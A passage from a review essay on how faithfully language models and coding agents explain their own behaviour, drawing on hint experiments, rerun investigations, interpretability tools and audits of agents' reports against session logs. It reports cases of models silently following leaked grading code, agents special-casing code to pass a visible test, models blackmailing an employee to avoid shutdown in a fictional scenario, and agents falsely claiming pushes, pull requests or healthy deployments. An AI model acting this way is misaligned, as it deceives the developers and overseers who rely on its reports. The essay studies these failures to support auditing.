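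One of R1's answers shows why judges disagree. The question was about a mentally competent 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin, and the prompt included grading code that accepted only B, asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 returned to the code several times, wrote that it shouldn't rely on it, and settled on C, respecting the refusal. It then answered B and argued confidently for a guardian without mentioning the code. Opus 4.8 counted this as crediting the hint, and Claude 3 Opus did not. Under either verdict, an auditor would have had good grounds for suspicion after reading the reasoning, but none from the final answer alone.

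### Leaving a cause out and giving a false one

A model's explanation may not be false even if it leaves out the hint. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. Hint experiments test for omissions, but they don't directly test whether the reasons a model gives influenced its answer.

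In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava argue that researchers have mistaken incompleteness for unfaithfulness, since a model that doesn't mention a hint may only have compressed its account. The paper responds to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), in which Barez and colleagues warned against treating written reasoning as a sufficient explanation without further checks.

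One of their arguments is that a model that leaves out the hint in one run may mention it in another. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question and calculated a score called faithful@k, the chance that at least one of *k* samples mentions the hint. If *n* samples moved to the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the score for a question is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the small model gemma-3-4b reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while two small Llama models stayed below 50%. With hints in metadata or in a visual pattern, the score hardly rose for any of the three.

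The score goes up with *k* whenever any sample mentions the hint, so the rise does not by itself show that the silent runs were merely incomplete, as Zaman and Srivastava take it to. If 2 samples in 10 mention the hint, the chance of finding a mention is 20% with one sample and 78% with five. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its runs would reach about 89% with sixteen. A model that almost never mentions one type of hint would also have a nearly flat curve for that type, so their reply that occasional, random honesty would have produced similar growth for every type is not quite right. The score at *k* = 1 matters most to an auditor, who usually has only one session to read.

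Their other main argument uses causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect a hint has through the written reasoning from the effect it has directly. Suppose the model gives the hinted option a probability of 10% when it sees the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it wrote for that version. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises the probability to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning the model wrote when it saw the hint raises the probability from 10% to 35%, so the effect through the reasoning is 25 points.

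These numbers are invented, but Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a clear effect through the reasoning for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning text never mentioned the hint. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which give the answer away. But in a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the reasoning under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely.

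In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at how a hint affects a chain of thought. They took 40 chains of thought in which a small version of R1 had followed a professor's wrong hint without mentioning it. They pasted the first sentence of each into a prompt with no hint and had the model finish it 100 times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they pasted in more of the text, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait", which often marks a model's decision to reconsider, appeared 30% less often when there was a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", because the hint seems to bias many small choices about which facts to recall and when to double-check.

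Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of an explanation false, and both studies show that researchers should not dismiss the text as empty. But I don't think this helps an auditor much. Reasoning that is influenced by a hint without mentioning it can persuade a reader just as it swayed the model, and each step may look reasonable. *Unfaithful chain-of-thought as nudged reasoning* argues that such nudges could cause some harmful behaviour but could not support complex scheming. That is somewhat reassuring, but an agent can write code that passes one test and nothing else without any complex scheming.

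*Thought Branches* also gives evidence of the opposite problem, in which a model states a reason that has little effect on its decision. In a fictional scenario, several models blackmailed an employee to avoid being shut down, and some wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." Macar and colleagues removed these sentences and resampled the text that followed until the idea no longer reappeared. This hardly changed the models' decisions. Sentences in which a model formed its plan had a larger effect. A reader who believed the statements about survival would probably have misjudged what caused the blackmail.

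### From quiz questions to coding sessions

A coding agent reads most of what influences it in files and command output, but quiz hints usually appear in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the location matters. They gave fifteen open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with text revealing the user's leanings. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

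When an answer agreed with the user's leanings, all fifteen models were less likely to write that they were tailoring it if the text revealing those leanings came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed the tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when they read it in a summary. Disclosure rates were higher throughout with a second judge model, but the pattern was the same.

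This experiment is the closest of these to an agent's work, but the researchers wrote the single tool call themselves and did not correct for chance as Anthropic did. Answers agreed with the planted preference between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the condition. Every question appeared with cues for each of two opposing sides, so answers that ignored the cue could still have agreed with it up to half the time. Some of the answers that did not disclose the cue may not have been affected by it.

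Asking for more disclosure had mixed results. How often models agreed with a hint without disclosing it depended on whether the hint appeared in tool output or a user message. When Gema and colleagues told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information, this difference shrank for seven models and grew for four. For some of the seven, it shrank mostly because the models disclosed less about the user's message. Luo and colleagues told two small models to ignore any opinion the user expressed. Among the answers that still moved to the user's suggestion, Qwen3.5-9B credited the suggestion in 1.9% of cases, down from 22.5%, and Gemma-4-12B never did. An agent told not to tailor its code to the tests may still do it and be less likely to say so.

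The rates from these experiments should not be applied to coding agents. They vary too much with the model, the hint and the judge. A model also has little need to write anything down to answer a quiz question, but often does during a long programming task. It is also less clear what a coding agent should disclose. A planted hint doesn't belong in a quiz question, but an agent is meant to read a project's tests and comments, and a report listing all of them would be of little use.

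A long and sensible chain of thought can leave out what decided the answer, and that finding does carry over. In the parse_duration example, the visible test is much like the leaked grading code, because it contains the exact string and the exact result that will pass. If the agent's reasoning never mentions the test, an auditor can't conclude that the test had no influence on the special-case branch. A better check would be to change the string in the test to "2h15m" and run the agent several more times. If the new branches match the new string, the test shaped them, even if the agent still blames a greedy regular expression in every report.

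## Checking self-explanations against reruns and model internals

When researchers plant a hint, they know what cause to look for, but most of a coding agent's mistakes have no planted cause. To check an explanation of an ordinary mistake, researchers can change the input and run the model again, or they can study the activity inside the network. Reruns are easier, since anyone who can send prompts to a model can do them. Reruns are also how researchers check claims about what happens inside the model.

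### Explanations as predictions

An explanation that names the real cause of a behaviour should help a reader predict what the model will do when the input changes, a property researchers call counterfactual simulatability. For example, a reader who believes the agent that said it chose library A for speed would expect it to choose library B in a project whose benchmarks show that B is faster, and to stay with A if someone deletes the stray comment. If deleting the comment makes the agent drop A, the explanation was wrong.

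Researchers can score a model's explanation by how much it helps a second model, the predictor, guess the first model's answers. The predictor sees an input and the first model's answer to it, then guesses how the first model would answer a slightly different input, once without the explanation and once with it. Researchers check both guesses by running the first model on the new input, so they don't need to know the true cause of its answer.

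One rerun proves little, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Its explanations vary too, according to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on self-explanations that warns against treating single runs as definitive evidence of faithfulness. It is safer to compare how often a behaviour occurs across several runs before and after a change.

### Investigating mistakes nobody planted

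*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and works out what triggers it. CHIVE runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collects 30 responses to each. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. An agent then tests possible causes in 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

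One investigation concerned this JavaScript function, part of a 50-line animation script that a user wanted explained:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Math.random() returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses.

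Gemma still got the range wrong about 93% of the time when given the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not to blame. With the names "upper" and "lower", it made the error about 57% of the time. Even with a comment explaining what the two parameters did, the error rate was about 73%. According to the investigating agent's report, Gemma traced each step of the arithmetic correctly and then usually gave the wrong range anyway, so checking only those steps would not have revealed the error.

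A thorough investigation cost about $1.90 in model fees, and a lighter version about $0.90. Cheaper models produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the cost of Opus. A weaker investigator may overlook interesting hypotheses, but it can't distort the measured effect of an edit. But Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the investigating agent's explanations to be partly wrong, and use only the measured outcomes as ground truth when they evaluate a method.

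CHIVE is biased towards causes that are easy to isolate. It investigates only behaviour that appears in at least 30% of responses, and for their evaluations the researchers kept cases with a concrete cause that a single edit could change. Most of the prompts were ordinary chats, and the responses were short. A coding agent that misbehaves once in fifty long sessions would be much harder and more expensive to investigate.

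### Where the written reasoning pointed elsewhere

The researchers also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with written reasoning switched on. One user had asked for a story about two shows from a list of 14. The model chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first in the list. When the investigating agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had similarly overlooked the effect of position.

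Researchers can also restart a model partway through its reasoning to find out which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues did this for mathematics problems in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They generated 50 new continuations from each step and counted how many reached the original answer. In one solution, two steps began with text about a possible error. The first, a general doubt about the problem's setup, had no effect on the chance of reaching that answer. The second identified a sign error in the position of one point and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

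Judge models that read the text identified the important steps somewhat better than a simple baseline, but they scored far below the best result possible given the noise in the measurements. Training a model for this task helped a lot on solutions that ended in a wrong answer and much less on those that ended in a right one. An auditor reading an agent's reasoning faces the same difficulty, because a sentence such as "let me double-check this" may mark the point where the agent found a bug, or it may have had no effect.

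### Knowing what matters and knowing where the line is

Two papers with the same lead author, published a few months apart, seem to conflict on how well models can explain their decisions. In the earlier paper, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to explain a decision by changing the input so that they would have decided the other way. In one task, the models judged whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The researchers collected each model's answer for all 1,600 possible combinations of these features, so they knew exactly which small changes would reverse a decision.

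When the models could make any change, they nearly always reversed the decision, but often by changing far more than necessary. To push a house above the threshold, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the data, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, the models usually changed too little. In a similar task about people's incomes, asking for the smallest change lowered the average share of changes that reversed the decision from 97% to 36%. Across all the tasks, the models found the smallest change only about 15% of the time.

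Poor arithmetic doesn't explain this, because o3 never failed a separate test of judging which of four houses was closest to a given one. Random variation doesn't explain it either. When the researchers tested Llama 3.3 70B's failed changes against 50 rewordings of the income question, 91.4% of them failed every time. The researchers also read 30 chains of thought from a version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that the model treated the decision as some other system's and never tried to predict its own answer.

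The later paper is more favourable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose descriptions differed in at most two details. If a predictor's accuracy is *A*₀ without the explanation and *A*₁ with it, the explanation's score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

which is the share of the possible improvement that it delivers. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 76%, for example, it delivers 6 of a possible 30 points and scores 20%. The models' actual scores ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' mistakes.

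Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

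Both results can hold because the tasks require different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a model's explanation is that a house is too small to be worth $1.5 million. This helps a predictor guess that the model would value a much larger house above the threshold, but it doesn't show whether another 500 square feet would be enough. The 2025 task required the exact point where the decision changed, whereas the 2026 score rose with any average improvement in the guesses.

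Much of that improvement also didn't depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points (from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude models). Another model's account of what makes a patient likely to have heart disease was nearly as useful as the model's own. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves by choosing a plausible cause.

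CHIVE looks for behaviour that seems unexpected, where the plausible cause is more likely to be wrong. There, ordinary models' explanations of their own behaviour did not help predictors. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the contrast with the 2026 paper. If they are right, an agent's explanations will be least useful for strange mistakes, which are the ones auditors most want explained.

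### Whether a model knows itself better than others do

A model has privileged access if it can use information about itself that an outside observer can't get from watching its behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the standard test in *Looking Inward*. They trained a model to answer questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. They then trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts its own behaviour better than the second does, it may be drawing on something internal.

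Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also had an advantage in predicting itself. But Llama had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answer, scoring 74.5% to GPT-4o's 76.5%. The models also failed on questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, and a coding session is far longer than any of the outputs tested.

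In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) did find privileged access in an experiment with hints. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict whether removing a hint would change its answer, and what the new answer would be. It got both right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same data about Qwen. Without the training, Qwen scored 8.9%. Li and colleagues still advise checking such self-reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

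Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same two models on CHIVE's much more varied edits, and neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more training data to appear on such varied tasks. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in this kind of evidence. A model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites another negative result, in which models were no better at guessing their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, than at guessing other models'.

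Training can improve self-prediction even without privileged access. When Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether a user's stated opinion had changed its verdict on a moral question, it answered yes every time. After they trained it to predict the results of CHIVE's experiments, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, never answered yes before training, and afterwards did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

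On new CHIVE cases, both trained models were nearly as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which had read only the transcript. So an auditor could have got predictions about as good from an outside model with no special training.

Training models to write open-ended explanations had mixed results. The larger model's accuracy at recognizing when a hint had affected its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. In other cases, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. The models had learned to support their explanations with specific experiments, and they often claimed confidently that an edit would change the behaviour when it would not have. Citing an experiment makes an explanation look much more like evidence, so a reader needs to know whether anyone ran the experiment.

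### How Claude added two numbers

Reruns show which parts of an input matter, but not how the model gets from the input to its answer. To learn this, researchers have to study the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its state at each layer as it processes text. They look for patterns, called features, that correspond to recognizable ideas, and trace how some features affect others.

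Anthropic researchers used this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They found two parallel processes, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

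The answer was right, and the method Claude described would have produced it, but Claude had not used that method. Nobody had given it a reason to hide anything. It had presumably learned to explain addition from text written by people, and learned to do addition separately, by whatever method worked during training. For the same reason, a coding agent could describe a textbook debugging procedure after finding the fix in some other way.

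Claims about internal processes need testing too, because researchers usually trace the features in a simplified copy of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team tested another finding. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude seemed to represent "Texas" internally before answering "Austin". The researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and Claude answered "Sacramento". This suggests that the Texas feature had helped produce the original answer.

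Later in 2025, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested whether Claude could notice changes of this kind, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into Claude's activations and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. It rarely reported an injected thought when there was none, so some of its statements about itself depended on its internal state.

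Another of Lindsey's experiments showed how this access can go wrong. Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply, and Claude usually called it an accident when asked. When Lindsey also inserted the pattern for that word into Claude's earlier activations, Claude more often said that it had meant to write the word, and made up a reason. An auditor has little reason to trust the self-reports of a model that detects a strong, artificial signal one time in five. The experiments also do not show whether it could report the ordinary influence of a test file on its code.

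### Turning activations into text

If a model's own account is unreliable, another system might describe its activations instead. Anthropic's natural-language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, do this with two modified copies of the model. Šekrst and Geld explain that the first copy turns an activation into a few short phrases, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from those phrases alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

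These descriptions have helped researchers find faulty training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. The descriptions pointed to this mistake, and the researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

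Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools help with everyday behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs Opus could also use one of three tools: a natural-language autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model that answers questions about activations), or a sparse autoencoder (which breaks an activation down into labelled features). The score is the chance that Opus rated a randomly chosen edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing would give 0.5.

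| What Opus 4.8 could use | Score for predicting Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, and the result was the same with a second target model and when GPT-5.5 made the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

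The descriptions usually included both the prompt feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that the feature caused the behaviour. A judge model found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 edits that changed the behaviour. Less explicit clues were more common, but the transcript generally contained the same information.

Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The predictor got this right when it had only the transcript. When it also had the autoencoder's descriptions, which were about listing famous streamers, it concluded that Gemma had chosen xqc for his fame.

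Earlier studies had found such tools useful, but on models that researchers had trained to hide something. A secret stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt, among many other things that the activations also represent. The tools may therefore still help when the cause is not in the text, for example when a model suspects that it is being tested and doesn't say so. However, the tools' descriptions are also hardest to check in those cases.

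A model's activations contain information that its written reasoning lacks. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognize unfaithful reasoning from how activations change across a model's layers and over the course of its reasoning. On Qwen3, the classifier's accuracy averaged 0.749 over five sets of questions, compared with 0.575 for a judge model that read the text and 0.5 for guessing. But the classifier learned from labeled examples, so some other method had to establish which reasoning was faithful. An auditor who learns that an explanation is unfaithful also still has to find the real cause.

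### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that natural-language autoencoders have a problem that better performance would not solve. Training rewards a description for containing enough information to rebuild an activation, not for correctly describing what the activation does. In their example, a description lists words that trigger an activation, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first part is enough to identify the activation, the second could be false or missing without changing the score.

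Anthropic's own measurements give this argument some support. The researchers removed individual claims about the prompt from the descriptions and measured how much worse the rebuilt activations became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but among the false claims, removing those related to the prompt did more damage than removing unrelated ones. This suggests a false claim can still help rebuild the activations if it is close to the subject. Invented details did not become rarer during training. The researchers tested only claims about the prompt, so their results don't show how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model is doing.

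Anthropic's researchers recommend treating the descriptions of Claude's activations as hypotheses, and they checked their main findings by other means. For instance, when Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and used the difference to alter Claude's internal state. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

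Šekrst and Geld accept that tests like this show that a state affects the output, but argue that the tests don't settle whether "plan" or "belief" is the right word for it. An auditor usually doesn't need to settle this, because a description that correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the state or the input is useful whatever we call the state.

The descriptions have practical limits too. Šekrst and Geld report that each of the Claude autoencoders reads only one layer of the network, about two-thirds of the way through, so it misses whatever the other layers represent. The copy that writes the descriptions is a full language model, and it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Anthropic therefore looks for themes in the descriptions rather than relying on any single claim.

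A description of a model's activations is still text that a model wrote, so it needs the same behavioural test as any other stated reason. For example, a tool might describe the agent's state as "fixing a greedy regular expression" when the agent adds the special case to parse_duration. An auditor could replace the regular expression in the original function with equivalent code that doesn't use one, keep the visible test, and run the agent several more times. If the agent still adds a branch for "1h30m", the regular expression was probably not the cause, even though both the agent's report and the description of its activations gave it as the cause.

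## Agents' reports compared with their logs in real coding sessions

Checking whether an agent ran the tests is much easier than checking why it added a special case. Several research groups have compared action logs with what agents told developers during ordinary work, with no planted hints. They found that reports leave out most of the work, and that many contain at least one claim that the logs contradict or don't support. Estimates of how often this happens vary from 0.1% to 37%, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

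### Where the sessions come from

Most of the evidence comes from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of coding-agent sessions from volunteers. The volunteers are developers who use an open-source tool from Entire.io to save their agent sessions on a separate branch of their project. The tool records the developer's prompts, the agent's messages and tool calls, and which lines of each commit the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues collect the sessions from public GitHub repositories.

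An early release contained just under 6,000 sessions, and by September 2026 the collection had almost 18,000, from more than 700 repositories. In the newer data, about 59% of the code agents produced ended up in a commit. Developers objected to an agent's output in nearly 46% of turns, which means many of them were paying attention to what the agent did.

These developers chose to publish their sessions and are probably early adopters. None of the sessions involve a company's private code. Claude Code produced 83% of the sessions in the early release and about 69% in the newer one, so the results describe Claude Code better than any other agent. Some failed sessions are probably missing, because a developer who abandons the work may never commit the log.

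### What reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the early release to measure how much of an agent's work appears in its report. They treated the agent's last message in each session as the report and had a language model split it into separate claims. Fixed rules then matched claims that named a file or command to entries in the log, and a judge model handled most of the others. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim refers to. If the log contains |*L*| actions and the claims refer to *m* of them, then

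omission = 1 − *m* / |*L*|

Omission averaged 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average. A summary has to be shorter than the work it describes, and the matching method makes a high score almost certain because each claim could match only one action. In a session with the median 59 actions and four claims, omission can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or 0.93, even if every claim is true and covers something important.

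They also measured recoverability, or how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading a file or running a command. The F1 score penalizes both listed actions missing from the log and logged actions missing from the list. It averaged 0.202, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Length explains much of this result as well. A reader who correctly lists four actions from a log of 59 scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or 0.13, close to the median of 0.14.

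Neither figure shows that agents conceal their work. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reviewer can't infer much from a report's length about whether the code has problems.

It matters more whether reports leave out what a reviewer needs to know. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, using 37 repair tasks from a standard benchmark. They wrote questions about the state of each agent's work, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. A model answered 52.0% of the questions correctly from the agent's reports and 92.7% from the full record of the session. On a sample of questions that two other models both labelled as useful for supervision, the scores were 55.3% and 91.4%.

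The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of this information. In one task, an agent working on Django, a framework for building websites, found that some sites with custom user accounts could crash instead of logging out a user who had changed their password and then visited from another device. The agent's reports did not explain this, so a developer who read only the reports would not have known to ask about it.

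Reports often mentioned the right subject but gave too little detail to answer the question. Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the information that readers couldn't recover to this problem. Adding a brief mention of the missing point made no detectable difference to scores, but adding the evidence behind it raised them by about 19 percentage points. A reviewer who only checks that a report covers every topic could easily overestimate how much it explains.

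Xu and colleagues used set tasks and model-generated questions, so the 52% figure may not apply to real sessions. Their results do show that reports can omit important problems as well as routine steps, which the omission score alone can't show.

### Reports that lean towards the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether agents' reports describe what they had planned to do instead of what they did. They reduced the plan *P*, the log *L* and the report *R* to sequences of six broad types of action. They then compared the sequences by their longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both, with or without other steps in between. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

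divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

Repair is the share of the report's steps that fit the plan, minus the share that fit the log:

repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files and makes two edits but never runs the tests, then reports, "Fixed the parser and ran the tests." It skipped one of the three planned steps, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps match the plan, but only the edit matches the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive repair score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

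On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps they had planned. The median repair score was zero, and only 38.7% of the 2,327 sessions with all three records had a positive score. But repair rose with divergence (rank correlation 0.55). Agents' reports matched the log when they followed their plans, but tended to look more like the plan when they departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich see this as a measurable case of the reconstruction that Suchman described in people.

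Some of this correlation follows from the formulas. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, any sequence of steps shared by the report and the plan also appears in the log, so repair can't be above zero. Only sessions that depart from the plan can have a positive score, so some correlation could appear even if plans had no influence on reports. The researchers showed that the lengths of the three records don't explain the result, but this doesn't remove the constraint. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would help show how much of the correlation comes from the formulas.

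The measure is also crude. An agent that planned to edit one file and edited another would count as having followed its plan. Reports also made so few claims that repair could take only a few values. The evidence that reports are biased towards plans is suggestive at best, but a reviewer can easily act on it by checking the log for each step that appears in both the plan and the report.

### False and unsupported claims

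An agent can also report work that it didn't do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to count such claims with their judge model, then tested the judge on 99 claims that the fixed rules had not settled. A human annotator, who could not see the judge's verdicts, decided whether an action in the log supported each claim. The judge accepted 67% of the claims and the annotator 36%. The judge accepted 37 claims that the annotator rejected, and the annotator accepted seven that the judge rejected.

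The human rejected claims such as "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local", when the log contained no push, and "Created PR #117", when the agent had only inspected an automated build and read some files. In both sessions the agent had done something related to the claim, which a careless judge might accept as support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published the judge's overall figure, 35.3% of claims unsupported, but drew no conclusions from it. The human's figure doesn't describe claims in general either, because the sample left out claims that the rules could settle.

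Yang and colleagues used human readers to study the kinds of false claims agents make. They started with SWE-chat cases in which a developer had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted it was wrong. An admission is only more text from the agent, so they also compared each claim with the session's records. Two of the researchers sorted 339 claims into four categories. A few claims fit more than one category, so the percentages add up to slightly more than 100%.

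| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent calls a task done when a required part is missing |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent adds four to-do files to the existing six and reports a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent presents a possible cause as an established one |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent uses a check on one version of a program as evidence about another |

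In one case of overstated success, a developer wanted an agent to update an existing pull request. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and wrote "Done." But the pull request was linked to a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then pushed to the wrong repository again before it found the mistake.

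One agent pushed a fix to a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The agent had credited the fix with a health check that an older commit had passed. Later checks showed that the old version was still running and the build of the new one had not started.

Another agent used a mock client, a simple stand-in for the real program, to test whether a plugin would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the developer's next attempt.

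Each of the three logs records a real success, so a reviewer who searched only for a passing test, a completed push or a healthy service might accept the report. To catch the error, the reviewer also has to check which branch, version or conditions the result applied to.

After a developer challenged a false claim, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 developer turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, and a tenth of cases took more than half an hour. These times exclude the pauses in which developers read the output and decided what to do. Developers expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of the messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, but some of them were probably annoyed more by broken code than by the false claim.

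All these cases involve errors that a developer noticed and an agent conceded. The mix of error types may be different among errors that nobody caught. A wrong total is easy to spot in a list of files, but a claim that code handles a rare condition may go unchallenged until that condition occurs.

### How often developers receive such claims

To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 sessions and chose one report from each where they could. Of the 435 reports they kept, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim: 62 contained one, 43 two, and 57 three or more. The researchers counted a claim only if there was evidence against it or it asserted something specific that went beyond what the records established. They did not count a claim merely because the agent had run no test.

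Chance variation in a random sample of this size gives a range of roughly 33% to 42%. Labelling errors add uncertainty, because one author labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people label them independently. The researchers don't present their figure as an estimate for all of SWE-chat, partly because their method was more likely to select some reports than others.

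*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) covers only problems that developers complained about. The study used 20,574 sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, another tool that saves conversations with coding agents. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and a second pass removed candidates with too little evidence. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers accepted 93% of a sample of 200.

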